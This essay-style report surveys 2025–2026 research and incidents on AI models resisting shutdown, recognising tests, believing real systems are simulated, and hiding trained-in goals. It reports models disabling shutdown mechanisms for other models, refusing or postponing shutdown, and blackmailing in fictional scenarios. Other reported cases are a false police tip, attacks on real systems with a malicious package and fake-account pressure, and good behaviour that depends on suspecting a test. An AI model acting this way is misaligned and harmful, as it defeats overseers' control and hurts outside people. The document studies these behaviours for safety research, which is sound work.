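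Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes two further studies. In one, by another team at Google DeepMind, models almost never schemed to preserve themselves unless the prompt stressed the importance of their goals. In the other, researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found that models protected other models from shutdown even when the prompt did not stress their goals. For instance, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a model it had a history of friendly interactions with. Neither a desire for its own survival nor a wish to finish its task explains this well.

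### Is the request genuine?

A model that wants to obey its operator may also keep working after a shutdown request because it doubts that the request comes from the operator. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a shutdown request partway through recordings of software work and had seven models respond. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask for a check of the request's signature to find out whether it was genuine. Two sets of recordings came from the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and a third, called SWE-chat, came from developers' real conversations with an AI agent.

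The models failed to stop in 0.8 percent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat. In separate runs without the signature check, the rates on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench were usually much higher. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models read while working. The right response to these was to carry on. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

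| Model | Failed to stop, with check | Failed to stop, without check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |

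Fable 5, a Claude model, behaved much as expected of a model that obeys genuine requests and distrusts unverified ones. It ignored almost a quarter of genuine requests and nearly all fake ones without the check, but stopped every time with it. The check may not explain the whole difference, because the version with the check also named a trusted operator and gave the model an explicit way to stop. Those additions may have made the instructions clearer, as Google DeepMind's rewording did.

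Doubt about whether the shutdown request was genuine does not explain every failure to stop. On Terminal-Bench, 38.6 percent of the responses that failed to stop described the request as suspicious, but few of these models used the signature check that could have shown whether it was genuine. On SWE-chat, 60.8 percent of the failures, around 175 of 21,000 responses, came after the check had confirmed the request. Some of the models put unfinished work first. Kimi, for instance, confirmed a request and then postponed the shutdown because it had a finished fix to submit.

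Some of these failures look more like mistakes about what to do than disobedience. In 18.5 percent of the SWE-chat failures for which Biyani and colleagues classified a reason, the model agreed to stop and mentioned no unfinished work, but chose the action that postpones the shutdown. In another response, the model treated a budget warning to stop immediately as a reason to apply a fix quickly. Biyani and colleagues used a separate AI system to classify the reasons from what the models wrote, and they caution that this does not establish why the models acted as they did.

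In all three sets of recordings, models stopped most often when the request was a notice that the task had been canceled. This fits a goal of finishing the task better than a goal of survival, because a cancellation makes finishing pointless. But the notice did not mention ending the model's session, so it may also have seemed less threatening.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested more directly what makes models break such rules. They built seven tasks, such as saving the results of a training run before someone switches off the machine. Each task had an approved procedure and a shortcut, and came in eight versions that varied factors such as how clear the rules were, how much was at stake, and whether the shortcut was useful. Ten models took the shortcut or a similar unapproved action in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. When the approved procedure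 could not work, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points (about 33 more runs out of 210). Stressing that success was critical had no comparable effect.

In these runs, behavior depended more on whether the task required the shortcut than on how dramatic the situation sounded. Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of the cases, so the average is not typical of every model. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues use "instrumental" only to label the kind of action and do not attribute a cause to it.

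Misunderstood instructions are a less convincing explanation for another experiment. In tests by Anthropic, models read in fictional company emails that they would soon be shut down or replaced, and some of them resorted to blackmail. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, a forum post that otherwise favors the ambiguity explanation, notes that the blackmail continued when the prompts included explicit safety warnings. But the models may have suspected that the company was fictional. In 33 percent of the runs where Gemini failed to comply in Google DeepMind's math environment, it wondered whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. The figure was 89 percent for failures in the version with a warning.

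### Good behavior in tests

A model that behaves well in a test may have good goals, or it may have other goals and believe that it is in a test, where misbehaving would bring it trouble and gain it nothing. Researchers call a model's recognition of tests "evaluation awareness." *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures it by counting how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it is in a test, and by asking the model to tell tests from real use.

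Evaluation awareness has made some test results hard to use. Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from its blackmail scenarios and two similar sets, according to a passage from its report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The model had often remarked that it was in a test, and Anthropic expected it to be aware of this even when it didn't say so.

Counting remarks can also mislead in the other direction. According to an unofficial summary by hugobowne in *Evaluation Awareness*, a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, made about 30 percent more such remarks than its predecessor in one audit. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them, with little change in how the model reasoned about tests.

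To find out whether good behavior depends on the belief, researchers can try to weaken the belief without changing the goals, usually through activation steering. As a model runs, its network produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers compare the activations for two kinds of text, such as descriptions of real and fictional scenarios, and find a pattern that distinguishes them. They then add or subtract this pattern while the model runs. If a model behaves well because its goals are good, subtracting the pattern for "this is a test" should not change its behavior.

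Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a safety report published with the model in 2025, includes experiments of this kind on scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave and on longer automated audits. Hua explains in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had become more aware of tests during training. Steering made it mention tests less and sometimes made it misbehave more. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports that misaligned responses rose from 0 percent before the intervention to 8 percent after it.

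The increase is evidence that some of the model's good behavior depended on what the researchers suppressed. But 8 percent may not be the model's true rate of misbehavior. One of the suppressed internal features was related to AI safety in general, so suppressing it might have weakened the model's concern for safety as well as its belief that it was in a test, which would be a change of goal. Changing a network's activations can also disturb its behavior in ways unrelated to either. In addition, Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on prompts that resembled some of these tests, so part of its good behavior may have been a habit tied to familiar scenarios.

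*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used steering to suppress or strengthen awareness of tests in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B. Without steering, the model favored its own preservation in 56.7 percent of cases. Suppressing the awareness hardly changed this rate, but there was probably little to suppress, since only 0.8 percent of the model's unsteered responses contained words that suggested awareness. Strengthening it reduced the rate to 39.9 percent. If the steering changed only what the model believed about its situation, this model favors its own preservation less often when it thinks it is in a test.

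The same paper found that Claude Haiku 4.5 favored its own preservation in only 12.7 percent of cases, but showed awareness of the test in 42.6 percent. The researchers could not steer that model, so they could not tell whether it had good goals or behaved well because it recognized the test.

An attempt to change behavior may also fail because the intervention is weak. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model that produces a particular marker in its output when a prompt looks like a test, so that researchers can see how well each method works. Telling the model that it was not in a test brought the marker close to zero. Telling it that it was in real use worked much less well, perhaps because a model in real use may still be under evaluation. Steering was also less effective than telling the model that it was not in a test. If steering is no better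 at changing other models' beliefs, good behavior that persists under steering could still depend on the belief that the model is being tested.

Recognizing a test could also make a model behave worse. A model that wants to please the researchers and believes they hope to see it scheme might scheme only in tests. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) presents evidence for this kind of link between sycophancy and behavior in tests. Models trained to be more sycophantic became more sensitive to signs of a test. In one model, GPT-OSS-20b, strengthening features related to sycophancy increased awareness of tests about as much as strengthening features related to scheming. Awareness of a test is therefore a poor guide to whether a model wants to please researchers or to scheme.

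Instead of changing the model, researchers can build tests that it cannot easily recognize. Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges were much less likely to recognize a shutdown test as a test when it came from a developer's real conversation rather than a benchmark.

### Real websites and supposed simulations

A model can also make the opposite mistake and take the real world for a test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of action that Claude models took on real systems:

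- running commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw,
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website,
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee,
- getting around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judges that the cases had minimal real-world impact. In its summary of the four kinds of action, Anthropic describes what the models did without attributing any of it to a belief that the websites were simulated.

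In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and performing them on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a police tip form. The model wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description, though the page contained no description, and submitted the tip. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates the incident to July 18. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

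At least three explanations fit. Haiku may have taken the page for a practice exercise in which a false tip could harm nobody. It may have known that the page was real and inferred from its instructions that it was allowed to submit forms. Or it may have given little weight to the people who would read the tip. One could test these explanations by rerunning the model on a harmless copy of the page, first with clearer signs that the page was real and then with a rule against submitting forms.

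Anthropic had run experiments like these a month earlier, on more serious incidents. In several cybersecurity exercises, models had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a secret. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but an error had left them connected, and they broke into real systems. In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have done this because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it withdrew that explanation as too confident, because the explanation had relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

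In the most serious of these incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic restarted the model from points before the upload, changed the evidence it saw, and recorded what it wrote and did. These are the approximate results from the point where it was about to commit to the plan.

| Evidence added | Wrote that the target might be real | Went on to act outside the exercise |
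|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 45% |
| Signs that the system was real | 88% | 45% |
| Signs that the system was simulated | Almost never | 45% |

If the model had acted because it was sure the internet was simulated, its behavior should have changed when it stopped being sure. Its behavior changed greatly only when it was told directly that the system was on the public internet. It then never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

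A belief that comes in degrees may explain both results. The model may stop only when its estimate of the chance that its target is real passes a threshold, just as the careful bird fled only when the chance of a hawk did. If the added signs raised the model's estimate from 5 to 30 percent and its threshold was 50 percent, it would admit that the target might be real and carry on anyway. A direct statement would raise the estimate to nearly 100 percent, and the model would stop. On this account, the model acts on its belief, but its threshold is too high because it gives too little weight to harming other people. The model may have both a mistaken belief and an unwanted goal.

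The task also seems to have influenced the belief. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, they classified 79 percent as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly did so in about 1 percent of its actions. When it admitted to some chance of real harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 percent of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7 percent. In one exchange it first put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent, then lowered this to 1 or 2 percent. A simple belief-desire explanation takes the belief as given and uses it to explain what the agent does, but here the model seems to have revised its belief to suit what it was already doing.

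Anthropic also looked for signs of doubt in the model's activations, using a tool that translates them into ordinary language. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model wrote that its surroundings were simulated, the translation described the surroundings as real. Anthropic calls this weak evidence because the translations sometimes include made-up details.

Two other models did similar things for apparently different reasons. One, an internal research model, spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and attacked several outside systems. It stopped after it recognized a real company's name. When Anthropic restarted it from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of runs. It stopped in every run when researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real, in 14 percent when the statement was neutral,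 and in none when the statement was that everything was simulated. Because the researchers wrote part of the model's reasoning, these statements may have worked partly as hints about what to do next.

The third model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company. But the company shared its name with the fictional target, and the model assumed that the company was part of the exercise. The model attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Its mistake was about permission, so telling it that the company was real would not have corrected it. All three models attacked real systems, and only the experiments showed that one was wrong about whether its target was real and another about whether the attack was allowed.

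Reminders of the rules also mattered, but their effect faded within a few turns. When Anthropic told Mythos 5 to leave alone any system not named in its task, the model stopped at once in 90 percent of runs. When the reminder came three turns earlier, the model stopped in only 40 percent. The model is unlikely to have forgotten the rule or changed its goals in three turns. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which a model continues a course of action because it has already started it. That would be closer to a rule follower's habit than to a decision based on beliefs and goals.

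The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found similar behavior in its own cybersecurity tests, which deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 acted outside the test's scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

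In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt that test as a simulation. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking the people it targeted were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with models from other companies. They recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model writes that everything is simulated.

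This is reasonable advice, but it makes simulated tests hard to interpret, because a model that believes its surroundings are simulated is then right. In Anthropic's simulation of its own incident, Mythos 5 took a seriously harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent. The newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why newer models behave better. They may have been trained better, or they may have recognized the test.

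Whether a convenient false belief excuses a model depends partly on what its developers asked for. *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* quotes Anthropic guidance that generally allows Claude to exploit design mistakes in its training environments, since this is unlikely to cause real harm. Under such a rule, the same act can be acceptable in a training environment and harmful outside it, so it matters a great deal whether the model can tell which it is in. When researchers asked Mythos 5 about the guidance, it proposed a stricter rule, partly because the two settings can be hard to tell apart.

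### A goal planted on purpose

Nobody knows for certain what the model's goal was in any of these cases. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) therefore planted a goal in a model and asked teams who did not know the goal to find it. The goal involved reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of these biases.

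Someone who saw only that the model put chocolate in unsuitable recipes might think it had a goal of adding chocolate, or that it had a goal of pleasing reward models and believed they like chocolate. The researchers could tell these explanations apart because they had taught the model about some biases without rewarding it for exploiting them, and it exploited those too. A general goal, combined with what the model had learned from the documents, would lead it to do this, but a collection of separate habits would not.

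Four teams then investigated the model. The three that had access to its internal workings and training data discovered the hidden goal. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its answers, did not.

Some of the successful teams searched the training data, where the invented documents were a valuable clue. Some used a technique that breaks a network's activations down into features that people can interpret. They also learned from the model's behavior, which gave them suspicions to check against the network and the data. The fourth team could check its suspicions only by asking the model more questions.

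Four teams are too few to measure how much the extra access helped. If all four had been equally likely to fail and exactly one did, the chance that it was the team with the least access would be one in four. The three successful teams had both kinds of extra access, so their success doesn't show which kind mattered more. The documents that gave the model its false beliefs also described them openly, but an unwanted goal that arose by accident might leave no such record in the training data.

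*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, a later post on Anthropic's blog from January 2026, reports a test in which audits before release could catch a model trained to sabotage the company when it did so overtly. The goal that Marks and colleagues planted was harder to find from behavior because most of the behavior it caused looked like ordinary helpfulness with a few odd touches.
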